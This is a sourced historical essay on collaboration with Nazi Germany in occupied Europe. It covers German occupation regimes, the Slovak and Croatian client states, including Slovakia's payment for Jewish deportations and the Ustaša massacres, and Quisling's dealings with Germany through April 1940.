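# What collaborators in occupied Europe received from Nazi Germany in return

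## How Germany ruled occupied Europe and what its helpers asked for

Historians of the Second World War mostly use "collaborator" to mean a person, party or government in a European country under Nazi German control that knowingly helped the occupier. Some collaborators kept railways, factories and police forces running. Others recruited soldiers, wrote propaganda or informed on their neighbours. Most wanted something in return, whether independence, a province, a peace treaty, the return of prisoners, a ministry, a salary or safety.

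Germany could not have run the continent without collaborators. According to EHNE, a French online encyclopedia of European history, the cooperation of occupied and allied countries was indispensable to the German war effort. The Holocaust also could not have reached the scale it did without this cooperation, according to the same source, since many governments willingly interned the Jews on their territory and handed them over.

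### The course of the war

What a helper could ask for depended a good deal on how the war was going. Germany broke up Czechoslovakia in March 1939 and conquered Poland that September. In April 1940 it attacked Denmark and Norway, and on 10 May it attacked in the west. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum dates the Dutch army's surrender to 15 May and the Belgian surrender to 28 May. France signed an armistice on 22 June. Britain fought on, but in the summer of 1940 a German victory looked almost certain, and anyone who wanted a good place in German Europe had reason to seek one early. German propagandists spoke of a "New Order" that would follow the victory, but no binding text ever defined it.

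After Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, nationalists in Ukraine and the Baltic countries saw a chance to win states of their own, and Germany demanded more weapons, food, workers and soldiers from its existing partners. In November 1942, after British and American troops landed in North Africa, German troops also occupied the south of France. After the last German forces at Stalingrad surrendered on 2 February 1943, promises of rewards after a German victory lost value every month, while Germany's need for help kept growing. In the summer of 1944 the western Allies broke out of Normandy and the Red Army destroyed the German front in Belarus. The Germans retreated from most of France and Belgium, and thousands of collaborators went with them.

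### Forms of German rule

Germany governed the countries it conquered in different ways. The form of rule it chose in each one largely determined whether there was anyone left to bargain with and what they could bargain over.

Collaborators had the least room to bargain in annexed territory. It had no national government, so a local helper could ask for favours for himself but hardly for a country. Hitler annexed western Poland in the autumn of 1939 and divided most of it into Reichsgaue, the provinces of the enlarged Germany. Raphael Lemkin, the Polish jurist who coined the word "genocide", collected the occupiers' laws during the war. In *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944), he observed that the Germans justified such annexations by racial theory, on the assumption that Germans already lived there. Germany treated Alsace and the Moselle department in much the same way from 1940, though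 France never ceded them by treaty.

A Reichskommissariat was a territory under a German civilian governor, the Reichskommissar. Norway became the first in the west. Hitler's decree of 24 April 1940, published in the first issue of the occupiers' official gazette, the *Verordnungsblatt für die besetzten norwegischen Gebiete* (1940), gave the Reichskommissar supreme power in civil affairs. He could govern through Norwegian officials and use the German police. Norwegian law stayed in force as far as it was compatible with the occupation, but he could make new law by ordinance. The post went to Josef Terboven, a Nazi party leader from Essen. *With fascism on the doorstep*, a history of the Nobel institutions under occupation, shows that it remained the centre of power even after Vidkun Quisling, head of the Norwegian party Nasjonal Samling (NS), received the title of minister president in February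 1942. The Netherlands also got a Reichskommissar, Arthur Seyss-Inquart, in May 1940.

The German army governed Belgium through a military administration based in Brussels, which also covered the two northernmost French departments. The Belgian government had gone into exile, but the secretaries-general, the senior civil servants of the ministries, stayed in their posts and issued regulations under German supervision. The generals chiefly wanted order and supplies. Military rule also left Belgium's political future open, which suited Hitler and gave rival Flemish movements something to compete over.

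France kept a government under an armistice that was to last until a peace treaty replaced it. Marshal Philippe Pétain's ministers settled at Vichy, a spa town in the unoccupied south. Their authority formally covered the occupied north too, but the City of Paris' *Vichy in Paris* describes the Germans as controlling justice, police, finance and the economy there. Vichy still had a fleet, an empire, a small army and a civil service, so it had more to offer, and for a time more to lose, than any other occupied country.

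Slovakia was a client state with its own government and flag, but Germany controlled its foreign, military and economic policy. Its bargain with Germany was about as close to an ordinary contract as any of these arrangements came. *Treaty Terms*, a press cable of 24 March 1939 held in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, set out the exchange. Germany undertook to protect Slovakia's political independence and territory, and in return German forces could build and occupy bases in specified zones. Slovakia also promised to run its foreign policy and its army in close agreement with Berlin.

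The scheme did not fit every case. Denmark's king, government and parliament kept working until 29 August 1943 while German troops occupied the country. In the Nuremberg trial transcript published by Harvard Law School, the French prosecutor Edgar Faure classified western Europe differently. He placed Norway and the Netherlands under civil administration, Belgium and France under military administration, and Denmark after 1943 under German police rule, but said the types always overlapped.

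Faure also argued that the Germans kept local governments and parties, when they could have annexed everything, because they preferred to maintain the fiction of independent states and control them from within through a friendly party. He was arguing a prosecution case, and in the "Germanic" countries the fiction was probably meant to be temporary. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Rule in Occupied Europe*, Germany ultimately intended to absorb countries like the Netherlands, to keep France and others dependent, and to annex and resettle most of the conquered east. The enlarged Germany, which would take in the Dutch, Flemings, Norwegians and Danes, was called the Greater Germanic Reich. A Dutch or Norwegian nationalist who offered his help in return for independence was therefore asking for something that German planners meant to abolish.

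### Whom to ask, and who could answer

A collaborator with a request had to work out which German agency to take it to, because several dealt with him and they had different aims.

The Foreign Office, under Joachim von Ribbentrop, handled relations with governments. Otto Abetz was its ambassador in Paris from 1940 to 1944. The military administration in France left political questions to him but kept day-to-day control of the country (EHNE, *Occupation Regimes and Logic*). *Opportunistischer Antisemitismus* (Lambauer 2005) counts Abetz's embassy, the army and the Reich Security Main Office (the headquarters of the German security police) among the bodies that shaped occupation policy in France up to 1942.

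Alfred Rosenberg, the Nazi party's chief ideologist, ran a foreign policy office that cultivated sympathisers abroad. A German report on the political preparation of the occupation of Norway, which a prosecutor read to the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, described Quisling's party as the only political group in Scandinavia worth serious attention. Rosenberg's support helped bring Quisling to Hitler's notice. In 1941 Hitler made Rosenberg minister for the occupied eastern territories, and nationalists there approached him with their hopes.

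The SS, Heinrich Himmler's organisation, ran the police, recruited foreign volunteers and was the strongest supporter of a Greater Germanic Reich. Its influence grew as the war went on. In August 1942 Martin Bormann, head of the party's chancellery, ordered that an SS office have the right to issue regulations on "Germanic" questions, and a decree confirmed this in February 1943. *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili* treats this as a dramatic change, because it put an intermediary between Hitler and Reichskommissare who had until then answered only to him.

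The minutes of an SS meeting in Berlin on 20 January 1943, from which Faure read at Nuremberg, show the quarrels between these offices. Seyss-Inquart had recently proclaimed Anton Mussert, the head of the Dutch Nazi party NSB, leader of the Dutch people. The SS men complained that this had had a very troublesome effect in other Germanic countries, above all in Flanders. The division between the offices was even harder to follow in Denmark, where Werner Best, the German plenipotentiary, was both a diplomat and an SS general.

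None of these officials could commit Germany on a country's future, because Hitler had reserved that power for himself from the start. When he made Konstantin von Neurath Reich Protector in Bohemia and Moravia in 1939, he decreed that Neurath would take orders from him alone, as the Evening Post's *German Protection* (1939) reported. The Norwegian decree also put Terboven directly under Hitler, and even the general who signed the French armistice did so on Hitler's commission. According to *9 April revised*, a study of the invasion of Norway, Hitler decided in 1940 that Germany would stay formally at war with Norway for as long as the wider war lasted. He never changed his mind, and no promise from Terboven or Rosenberg could alter that decision.

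### State collaboration and collaborationism

Before 1940, "collaboration" was a mild word in both French and English for joint work in literature, science or administration. In *Collaboration and Its Political Functions*, the political scientist P. E. Digeser (2021) traces how it took on a negative meaning. The armistice required French officials to work with the German military authorities, and in October 1940 Pétain announced on the radio that he was entering the path of collaboration, by which he meant a partnership. By December, Charles de Gaulle, the leader of the Free French in London, was telling listeners that it amounted to using France for Germany's war.

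Most historians start from the distinction Hoffmann (1968) drew between state collaboration and collaborationism in *Collaborationism in France during World War II*. In state collaboration, an existing government cooperates, willingly or unwillingly, for what it sees as the interest of the state. This depends on occupier and occupied both wanting public order and a working economy. Vichy is the standard example. Collaborationists helped Germany because they shared its ideology or wanted it to win.

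A government could provide policemen, coal, trains and a population that mostly obeyed. A collaborationist party could provide enthusiasm and some volunteers, but in most countries it was unpopular. So the Germans usually preferred to work with the government. EHNE notes that Berlin showed little interest in bringing extremists to power as long as the traditional elites were ready to cooperate and keep order. The people who most wanted a German victory therefore often had the least bargaining power. Their chances improved only after 1941, when the older elites began to hold back. Quisling's appointment in 1942 raised hopes among his counterparts elsewhere, but the Paris collaborationists did not get their first seats in the French government until the end of 1943.

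The two groups overlap. Plenty of collaborationists thought of themselves as patriots, and Vichy had ideological aims of its own, since its leaders used the defeat to replace the republic. It is even harder to decide who counts as a collaborator at all. The historian Philippe Burrin, whom Digeser discusses, excludes people who were only trying to get through the occupation, and prefers the term "accommodation" for what they did. Under a stricter test, which asks whether someone carried out a wrongdoer's plan, even the officials who kept the electricity on in Paris might qualify. This problem matters less for a study of bargains, because a person who asked the Germans for a reward generally knew whom he was helping.

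### What they wanted in return

The largest request was for sovereignty, which both nations that had lost a state and movements that had never had one asked for. Territory came next. Some governments wanted to undo the borders drawn after 1918, while Vichy mainly wanted to keep what France already had, including its empire. Vichy also wanted its soldiers back and a peace treaty that would end the occupation and its costs. Germany held about 1.8 million French prisoners of war, who under the armistice were to stay in captivity until peace came.

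Parties and individuals asked for smaller things, and sometimes got them. Party leaders usually wanted office. Money came through salaries, subsidies, confiscated property and business contracts, though much of it was not German. Under the "clearing" system, an exporter who sold to Germany was paid in his own currency by his country's central bank, which was left with a claim on Berlin. Lemkin thought the resulting boom in some countries was false, and compared it to a drunk's hazy state of mind. For Slovakia in 1939, protection meant security from its neighbours, but by 1944 it more often meant transport east by lorry to escape the Allies and the resistance.

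Many of these requests failed. Calling every failure a broken promise lumps together at least four different things.

1. A signed agreement that Germany did not carry out. The terms exist in writing, and the person who signed had the authority to do so.
2. An assurance from an official who lacked that authority. Abetz could be conciliatory about France's place in Europe, but he could not give it one. Whether he deceived his listeners or overestimated his own influence has to be settled case by case.
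3. A deferred promise, meaning a reward that Germany would settle or pay only after it had won the war. The armistice contains one: Germany declared its intention to reduce the occupation of the French west coast once hostilities with England had ended. They never ended on German terms, so nobody can show that Germany would have kept its word, or that it would not.
4. A hope that nobody in Berlin had endorsed. Vichy's wish to be an equal partner in building a new Europe belongs here. Abetz reported that Hitler stammered over the very word *Kollaboration*.

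The categories overlap. Digeser argues that Germany deliberately encouraged Vichy's hopes with no intention of satisfying them, and a hope that German negotiators sustain for two years is not entirely the petitioner's own invention. Still, a charge of bad faith needs different evidence in each case. Proving the first requires a text, while judging the second requires some knowledge of who backed the speaker.

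To judge any of these bargains fairly, one has to compare what the collaborator asked for, what a German promised and on whose authority, and what Germany delivered. For example, the Vichy government asked to return to Paris. The armistice, in the English text of the World War II Database's *Franco-German Armistice* (1940), allowed the move and guaranteed German help in governing the unoccupied zone from the capital. Germany never let it happen, and Pétain's ministers stayed in Vichy's spa hotels until the Germans took them away in August 1944.

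## Slovakia from 1939 and Croatia from 1941: independence in name

Germany recognised and maintained states for only two of the national movements that asked it for one, the Slovak and the Croatian. Each state had a government, a flag, an army and envoys abroad. It is less clear how much the two governments could decide for themselves, and historians have changed their minds about this, especially in the Slovak case.

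### Hitler's ultimatum to Tiso

Slovakia became autonomous inside Czecho-Slovakia in October 1938, a week after the Munich Agreement. Hlinka's Slovak People's Party, led by the Catholic priest Jozef Tiso, took complete power there. In November Germany and Italy awarded the south of the province to Hungary. Tönsmeyer's *Die Bedeutung der Slowakei für das Deutsche Reich in den Jahren 1939-1945* puts the loss at 10,423 square kilometres and about 860,000 people, roughly a fifth of Slovakia's land and a quarter of its population. Most of these people were Hungarians, but 276,000 were Slovaks. From then on, any Slovak government had good reason to fear that Hungary would try to take the rest.

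Germans disagreed about what to do with Slovakia. A record of Hermann Göring's views from the autumn of 1938, published by the Harvard Law School Library Nuremberg Trials Project, shows that he wanted to support Slovak moves towards independence because Czechoslovakia without Slovakia would be "still more at our mercy". He also wanted air bases there for use against the east. According to Tönsmeyer, leaders of the German minority wanted Germany to annex at least the west of Slovakia, while the general staff preferred to leave it within Czechoslovakia. Hitler had earlier meant to give it to Hungary as a reward for helping to destroy Czechoslovakia.

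On 9 March 1939 the Prague government removed the Slovak cabinet and sent in troops. Two days later, at about 10 p.m., two senior Nazis and five German generals walked into a meeting of the new cabinet in Bratislava and told the ministers to proclaim independence. One of the Nazis was Seyss-Inquart, later Reichskommissar in the Netherlands. The British minister in Prague described this in a dispatch that PHDN, a French history website, reproduces from the Nuremberg record. Karol Sidor, the new prime minister, hesitated, so the Germans turned to Tiso.

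Tiso saw Hitler in Berlin on 13 March. The German minutes, which a prosecutor read to the International Military Tribunal, show Hitler claiming that he wanted nothing from Slovakia and had no interests east of the Carpathians. He said that if the Slovaks wanted independence, he would support and even guarantee it. If they hesitated, he would leave them to events for which he was no longer responsible. He told Tiso they had hours to decide, not days. Ribbentrop then produced a report that Hungarian troops were moving on the Slovak border. He also gave Tiso a draft independence law, already in Slovak.

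Tiso did refuse to declare independence on the spot and insisted that the Slovak parliament do it, according to *The Slovak State's Establishment*, a leaflet from Slovakia's Nation's Memory Institute (ÚPN). Some deputies worried that the new state would be too small. According to Fandom's *Slovak Republic*, Franz Karmasin, who led the German minority, warned them that any delay would end with Hungary and Germany dividing the country. The deputies voted unanimously for independence on 14 March. German troops marched into the Czech lands at dawn the next day.

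Some Slovak politicians wanted independence and had been discussing it with Göring for months. But Hitler chose the day, and he got the Slovaks to agree by threatening to let Hungary occupy Slovakia.

### The Treaty of Protection and the Hungarian attack

Tiso telegraphed Hitler to ask for protection, and Hitler accepted in a single sentence, which the Northern Advocate (1939), a New Zealand newspaper, printed on 18 March. The Evening Post reported that Tiso told the press a few days later that Slovakia was under German protection but was "not a protectorate". The two governments signed the Treaty of Protection in two stages, on 18 and 23 March. Article 1 contained the German guarantee. Article 2 let Germany garrison its bases at whatever strength it thought necessary, in a zone that ran from Slovakia's western border to the eastern edge of the Little Carpathians, the White Carpathians and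 the Javorník mountains. Articles 3 and 4 tied the Slovak army and foreign policy to Berlin. Under Article 5, the treaty took effect at once and ran for 25 years.

A confidential protocol covered the economy. In the paragraph read to the International Military Tribunal, the two governments agreed that natural resources Slovakia did not need would go "in first line" to Germany. A German agency took over geological research, and the Slovak government promised to review existing mining concessions and cancel those whose owners had neglected their legal obligations. According to Tönsmeyer, Ribbentrop would not have signed the treaty without this protocol. In August 1939 a further agreement gave the German army sovereign military rights in the western zone.

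Germany's rights were specific and it could use them at once. Slovakia's main benefit was the guarantee in Article 1, but Tönsmeyer notes that Germany reserved the freedom to decide how to respond if Poland or Hungary attacked. Apart from Germany itself, those were the only neighbours against whom Slovakia needed a guarantee.

Hungary attacked eastern Slovakia on 23 March, the day Ribbentrop completed the treaty in Berlin. Germany sent no troops to help, and in early April the Slovaks ceded a strip of about 1,700 square kilometres with some 70,000 inhabitants. Germany could have argued that the reservation covered the case, but judged by Article 1 alone, the guarantee had failed on its first day. Hungary stopped at the strip, probably more because Germany wanted to keep a Slovak state for its own purposes than because of the treaty.

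Even then, plans to partition the state still circulated in Berlin, and the German army wanted to annex it. Tönsmeyer argues that Slovakia secured its existence only by joining the attack on Poland in September 1939. Hitler told the Slovak envoy on 21 October that Slovakia's conduct had finally established the Slovak state. In November Germany also let Slovakia take back the border districts that Poland had seized in 1938 and some villages lost to Poland in the early 1920s. The gain was small, but Slovakia had asked for it, earned it and received it within three months, and hardly any other transaction with Germany in these years went so smoothly.

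The land that mattered more was in the south, held by Hungary, another German ally. Slovak politicians hoped to earn it back by fighting the Soviet Union, and in 1941 they sent two divisions. Tönsmeyer points out that the German high command at first wanted its allies to send as few troops as possible, so that their contributions would not limit Germany's choices in any later settlement. After Stalingrad it pressed for more, but by then the allies no longer believed in the German victory that was supposed to bring their rewards. Almost 3,000 Slovak officers and men went over to the Soviet side in 1943, and Slovakia did not recover the south while its alliance with Germany lasted.

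### Salzburg, July 1940

For about a year, Germany found it useful for Slovakia to look independent. Hans Bernard, the German envoy in Bratislava, called the country a visiting card, meant to show the small states of south-eastern Europe, and especially the Slavic peoples, how well a small nation could live under German protection. *Nemecký poradca Erich Gebert a jeho snahy o ovplyvnenie priebehu arizácií* (Nižňanský and Psicová, 2021) quotes a later text in which Bernard added that this display was always going to be temporary. While it lasted, Ribbentrop told German officials not to press Nazi ideas on the Slovaks.

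In June 1940, with France defeated, Bernard advised Berlin to stop using Slovakia as a showcase. He wrote that Slovakia belonged to Germany's living space and that only German wishes counted there. The immediate problem was Ferdinand Ďurčanský, who ran both the interior and foreign ministries and pursued an independent foreign policy. Bormann and the leaders of the German minority wanted to reduce Slovakia to something close to a protectorate, and German business circles favoured a customs and currency union. The Foreign Office, which wanted to protect its own authority, persuaded Hitler that replacing ministers would be enough.

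Hitler and Ribbentrop met the Slovak leaders at Salzburg on 28 July. The Germans accused them of failing to keep their side of the treaty, and argued that Germany, as guarantor of Slovak independence, could not tolerate an "inner decomposition" that endangered it. They thus used the article meant to protect Slovakia from its neighbours to justify choosing its ministers. Tiso had to drop Ďurčanský. Vojtech Tuka, the prime minister and the Germans' favourite, took over foreign affairs, and Alexander Mach became interior minister. Tuka then consulted Ribbentrop, through the German legation, before making even trivial decisions.

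Germany then sent advisers to most branches of the Slovak government, 70 to 80 people including support staff. Nižňanský and Psicová warn against treating Salzburg as the start of German interference. The Germans had already helped push Sidor out of politics in 1939, and before the attack on Poland they gave the Slovaks the text of a poster that went up all over the country.

By this time Germany was also buying large amounts of Slovak goods on credit. It paid for them through the clearing system, and from August 1940 the Slovak side had to pay its exporters at once, however much Germany already owed. Tönsmeyer puts the German debt at 86 million Reichsmarks in 1940, almost two-thirds of the Slovak state budget. By the end of July 1944 it had reached about 574 million, twice the Slovak state's expenditure. Germany paid no interest on the debt. German investors held 4 percent of the shares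 in Slovak companies in 1938 and 51.6 percent in 1942.

### The payment for deported Jews

In 1942 Slovakia agreed to pay Germany to take its Jewish citizens away. Slovakia's own leaders had begun the persecution. Beránek (2024), in *Transit camps during the first wave of deportation from Slovakia in 1942*, writes that Tiso's autonomous government had already deported about 7,500 Jews in 1938 to territory just awarded to Hungary. The new state issued its first anti-Jewish decree in April 1939. After the Salzburg conference, the SS officer Dieter Wisliceny arrived as adviser on Jewish affairs, and the measures became harsher.

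On 24 October 1941, at Hitler's headquarters, Himmler told Tuka and Mach of the plan to deport Europe's Jews to occupied Poland. Beránek, following the historian Ivan Kamenec, finds that the Germans did not have to press them, because both men liked the idea. Tuka then settled the matter with the new German envoy, Hanns Ludin, and let only a small circle know. The first train left Poprad on 25 March 1942, carrying young women and teenage girls. By October the Slovak authorities had deported about 58,000 people.

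In a draft note of 29 April 1942, the German legation asked Slovakia for 500 Reichsmarks per deported Jew to cover food, clothing, housing and "vocational retraining". Jewish Virtual Library's *Expenses for Food, Clothing, and Housing for Jews from Slovakia* prints the text. Also on 29 April, a transport of 1,004 people from Žilina reached Auschwitz, and the camp registered just over 700 of them. Piotr Setkiewicz, the historian interviewed in the Auschwitz Museum's *Deportations of Jews from Slovakia*, concludes that the SS killed the rest, including mothers with small children.

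In return, according to The Jewish Press (2012), Germany guaranteed that the deportees would never come back and that it would make no claim on their property. The second guarantee was financially valuable because Germany might otherwise have demanded a share of the houses and businesses that Slovaks were taking over. But Setkiewicz estimates that the fees came to nearly as much as the state expected to earn from the confiscations, and infers that the Slovak authorities cared more about getting rid of the Jews than about the profit. Tönsmeyer, in her later book *Das Dritte Reich und die Slowakei* (2003), argues that the government wanted the property and, having made its owners destitute, accepted the German offer to avoid supporting them. These two views are easier to reconcile if the treasury's earnings are distinguished from what individual Slovaks gained from cheap Jewish property.

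For 58,000 people the fee would have come to 29 million Reichsmarks, about a tenth of what Germany owed Slovakia for goods in 1942. It is uncertain how much of the fee Slovakia paid. When the Slovak Jewish community later sued Germany for the money, it told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA) that official Slovak records showed payment of only part of the sum. JTA's wartime report *Germany Earns Millions on Deported Jews in Trading Arrangement with Slovakia* cites an unnamed informant who claimed that Germany was deducting the fee from its trade debt. His figure of 4,000 marks per person is wrong, but the debt he gave, 2.5 billion crowns, fits Tönsmeyer's numbers fairly well, so the deduction is at least plausible.

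Raul Hilberg's *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961) records that Croatia agreed in October 1942 to pay 30 Reichsmarks for each Jew it handed over. This qualifies the claim by Setkiewicz and The Slovak Spectator (2000) that Slovakia was the only state that paid to have its Jews deported.

The deportation trains from Slovakia stopped that same month. Some ministers, churchmen and the Vatican had protested, soldiers had brought home accounts of the killing in the east, and Tiso declined to deport the roughly 24,000 Jews who remained. Germany did not force Slovakia to resume the deportations for almost two years.

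### The uprising of 1944

On 29 August 1944 Slovak resistance groups rose against Tiso's government, and much of the army in central Slovakia joined them. The government could not put the rising down, and German troops moved in. Tönsmeyer rightly argues in her 2003 book that they came to protect Tiso's government from its own opponents, but Tiso now governed only as far as the German army let him. The treatment of the remaining Jews shows this most clearly. ÚPN notes that about 20,000 people had escaped the earlier deportations through exemptions, and that the Germans now ignored those exemptions. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, German units deported about 12,600 more people, most of them to Auschwitz, Theresienstadt and other camps. Tiso stayed in office until the Red Army drove him out.

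### Croatia: Bosnia gained, Dalmatia lost

When Germany attacked Yugoslavia on 6 April 1941, it wanted Vladko Maček, whose Peasant Party had the support of most Croats, to lead a separate Croatia. He refused. On 10 April, as German troops were entering Zagreb, a retired officer named Slavko Kvaternik proclaimed the Independent State of Croatia on the radio, with Edmund Veesenmayer, a German Foreign Office agent, directing events. Power went to the Ustaša, a small fascist movement whose leader, Ante Pavelić, arrived from exile in Italy five days later with a few hundred followers. Unlike Tiso, who had led the largest party in Slovakia, Pavelić owed his position almost entirely to the invaders.

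Pavelić did far better than Tiso in territory, at least on paper. His state included all of Bosnia and Herzegovina, stretched almost to Belgrade, and was much larger than the self-governing Croatia that the Yugoslav government had conceded in 1939. Only about half of its more than six million inhabitants were Croats, and nearly a third were Serbs.

Mussolini had sheltered the Ustaša for years and expected Dalmatia in return. Hitler regarded Croatia as part of Italy's sphere and told the Croats to settle the matter with Rome. In the Rome agreements of 18 May 1941, Pavelić ceded much of the coast, including Split and Šibenik, and most of the islands. He kept Dubrovnik and a few large islands such as Brač and Hvar. Croatia also promised to keep no navy in the Adriatic and to build no fortifications along the coast. Pavelić offered the crown to an Italian prince, the Duke of Spoleto, who accepted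 it but never visited Croatia.

Italy in exchange guaranteed Croatia's independence and its remaining territory, much as Germany had done for Slovakia. But Italy had taken Croatian land itself, while Germany had only stood aside as a neighbour took land from Slovakia. Losing Dalmatia was a ruinous start for a nationalist movement, since the region mattered at least as much to Croatian nationalists as Bosnia did.

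Germany and Italy divided Croatia along a line from north-west to south-east, with German troops to the north and Italian troops to the south. The Ustaša began massacring Serbs within weeks, and the survivors rebelled. In late summer the Italian army reoccupied much of its zone and took over civil authority along the coast, so Croatian officials in a large part of the country answered to an Italian general. The Italians later armed Serb nationalist bands there against the communist-led Partisans, although the bands were also enemies of the Croatian state.

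Germany wanted Croatia's raw materials, above all bauxite from Herzegovina and iron ore from Bosnia. In a confidential protocol of May 1941, Croatia agreed to let Germany exploit its industrial raw materials and to pay for the German troops on its soil. As Pavelić lost territory to the rebellion, he needed more German soldiers and had to pay for them too. German officers also commanded the best Croatian units. Glaise von Horstenau, the German general in Zagreb, wanted Hitler to drop Pavelić, but Hitler kept him, and the German envoy, Siegfried Kasche, defended Pavelić to the end.

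After Italy surrendered on 8 September 1943, Pavelić declared the Rome agreements void and announced that Dalmatia was Croatian again. Hitler agreed, but the Germans put Istria and Rijeka under their own civil administration and kept Croatian officials out of Zadar, which Italy had held since 1920. The Partisans took Split as soon as the Italians gave up, and the Germans needed more than two weeks to drive them out. The German army then ran the parts of the coast it held as a front line against an Allied landing, and Pavelić could hardly appoint a mayor in the region without a German officer's consent. By the end of 1944 the Partisans held nearly all of it.

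### How much room each government had

In her 1996 article Tönsmeyer described Slovakia as a "model satellite". By 2003, after working through the German advisers' files, she had come to think that both "satellite" and "puppet" were misleading. The advisers could not give orders, and Slovak officials stalled them, mislaid documents, falsified statistics and claimed to have misunderstood. The Slovaks cooperated when they wanted German expertise, but German attempts to remodel the ruling party and its mass organisations on Nazi lines had almost no success.

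Nižňanský and Psicová describe how Erich Gebert, the adviser at the economics ministry, tried between 1941 and 1943 to influence how Slovakia disposed of Jewish property. In June 1942 he proposed that buyers who held government bonds should get preference when the state sold Jewish real estate. The ministry filed his letter without a reply. When a German and a Slovak firm both wanted a chemical works belonging to a Jewish family in Budapest, Tiso negotiated with Ludin in person. The two firms split it for about a quarter of the original price.

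This was real bargaining, which the word "puppet" obscures. But the arguments Gebert was losing were about who in Slovakia should profit from plunder, and Germany could concede that question. It had treaties for manganese and arms deliveries, so it did not need an adviser to persuade the Slovaks to provide them. Slovak leeway was widest in domestic affairs, and after Salzburg every minister knew that Hitler could quickly reduce it. It would probably not have outlasted a German victory. Tönsmeyer's earlier article cites SS plans to Germanise some of the Slovaks, deport or kill the others, and settle their land.

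If Slovakia had more autonomy, Tiso was also more responsible for how he used it. James Mace Ward's biography *Priest, Politician, Collaborator* (2013) credits Tiso with resisting German influence and outmanoeuvring the radicals around Tuka. But Ward found little evidence that Germany pressed him hard over the deportations, and considerable evidence that he resisted appeals to stop them. Tiso's exemptions were few, often expensive, and went mostly to converts and people useful to the economy. Slovakia halted the deportations in October 1942 without serious penalty, which makes it hard to argue that it had no choice when they began in March.

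Croatia had less freedom to act than Slovakia by almost any measure, with two foreign armies in the country and a rebellion it could not defeat. Jozo Tomasevich, in *War and Revolution in Yugoslavia* (2001), calls it an "Italian-German quasi-protectorate". An American military tribunal at Nuremberg went further in 1948, ruling that Croatia had been an occupied country throughout and that the occupier was therefore responsible for its acts.

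Alexander Korb's *Im Schatten des Weltkriegs* (2013), a study of Ustaša violence, complicates that ruling by showing that the Ustaša planned and carried out the mass murder of Serbs, Jews and Roma largely on their own initiative. In June 1941 Hitler encouraged Pavelić to pursue a policy of national intolerance for fifty years, but German officers on the spot soon complained that the massacres were driving Serbs into the hills. The Ustaša continued them anyway. Pavelić could not keep Split or choose where his best regiments fought, but he could decide to destroy a large part of his own population. His men murdered more than 300,000 Serbs.

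## Norway, 1939 to 1945: Quisling's six-day government and his premiership under Terboven

Tiso and Pavelić asked Germany for new states, but Vidkun Quisling's Norway had been independent since 1905. Quisling first asked Germany to help him take power, and after Germany occupied Norway, he spent almost five years asking it to restore the country's independence.

Quisling was a former general staff officer who served as defence minister from 1931 to 1933 and then founded Nasjonal Samling. Henningsen's *Der Prozess gegen Vidkun Quisling* puts the party's 1933 vote at 27,850, about two percent, and its membership just before the occupation at around 2,000. The party never won a seat in the Storting, the Norwegian parliament. With so few followers, Quisling had little to offer Germany except information and his willingness to be the Norwegian who invited its troops in.

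### Berlin, December 1939

On 11 December 1939 in Berlin, Quisling and his associate Albert Viljam Hagelin, who spoke fluent German, met Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the German navy. The minutes appear in *Preliminary Report on Germany's Crimes Against Norway* (Palmstrøm and Torgersen, 1945), the Norwegian government's submission to the Nuremberg tribunal. Quisling claimed that the Norwegian government had secretly agreed to let British troops land near Stavanger. His party wanted to forestall this by offering bases to the German armed forces, and he said it already had men in the railways, the post office and communications.

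Under the plan described in a note by Rosenberg, hand-picked Norwegians would train in Germany, return home and seize the key points in Oslo. The new government would then call in German ships and troops waiting near the approach to the city. Quisling expected part of the army to join him and thought the King would accept the result. Rosenberg credited him with 15,000 party members and 200,000 to 300,000 supporters. The party had stood in two parliamentary elections and done very badly, but Rosenberg wrote that it had not taken part in any.

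Raeder had his own reasons to listen to Quisling, because he had been urging Hitler since October to consider bases on the Norwegian coast (Mispelkamp 1985, *The Kriegsmarine, Quisling and Terboven*). But he was wary of Quisling. On 12 December he warned Hitler that with such offers it was impossible to know how far a man wanted to advance his own party and how much he cared about German interests.

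Hitler received Quisling twice, probably on 14 and 18 December, although Rosenberg's office dated the first meeting to the 16th. According to the office's report, part of which a prosecutor read to the International Military Tribunal, Hitler said repeatedly that he would prefer Scandinavia to stay neutral. Yet Raeder recorded that the first conversation led Hitler to order the high command to prepare an operation against Norway. Quisling therefore helped bring about the invasion, even if the navy's arguments probably influenced Hitler more.

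Quisling received money in return. Palmstrøm and Torgersen report that in January 1940 the Germans settled on 200,000 gold marks, and later decided on 10,000 pounds a month for three months from 15 March. Only one of those monthly instalments can have fallen due before the invasion.

Quisling had no part in the planning. Raeder had suggested that the high command work out the occupation with him, but when General Wilhelm Keitel set up a planning staff in January, he drew it from the German services and put it under Hitler's personal direction. Nobody told Quisling the date, though he may have guessed that an attack was close when the Germans called him to Copenhagen in early April to answer questions about Norwegian defences. Ribbentrop later said that even he had learned of the plan only 36 hours before the attack.

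### Six days in April 1940

The Germans planned to take Oslo on the morning of 9 April and capture the King and the government. A Norwegian shore battery sank the cruiser *Blücher*, which was carrying the troops sent to occupy the capital, and King Haakon VII, his ministers and the Storting escaped inland.

Curt Bräuer, the German minister in Oslo, still hoped to come to terms with the lawful government. But that afternoon Hans-Wilhelm Scheidt, an official whom Quisling had requested in December as his liaison, told Quisling that if he formed a government, it would have Hitler's personal approval. At about half past seven Quisling went on the radio, proclaimed himself prime minister and cancelled the mobilisation of the army. He then ordered a colonel to arrest the lawful government and tried to give orders to the Oslo chief of police, but both men ignored him.

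Scheidt had no power to recognise a government, but Hitler recognised Quisling's within a day. On 10 April Bräuer travelled to Elverum, where the ministers had taken refuge, and demanded on Hitler's orders that Haakon appoint Quisling. Haakon told his cabinet that neither the people nor the Storting had confidence in Quisling and that he would abdicate rather than appoint him. The ministers backed Haakon unanimously.

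Germany wanted a Norwegian government that could stop the fighting, but having Quisling at its head made Norwegians more determined to resist. Bräuer and a group of prominent Norwegians, including some of Quisling's former allies, arranged for an Administrative Council to run the occupied districts. Quisling stepped down on 15 April. Hitler wrote to thank him and guaranteed him an unspecified position in the new government. The council could not end the resistance either. On 24 April Hitler created the Reichskommissariat, which *9 April revised* describes as the third German attempt in little more than two weeks.

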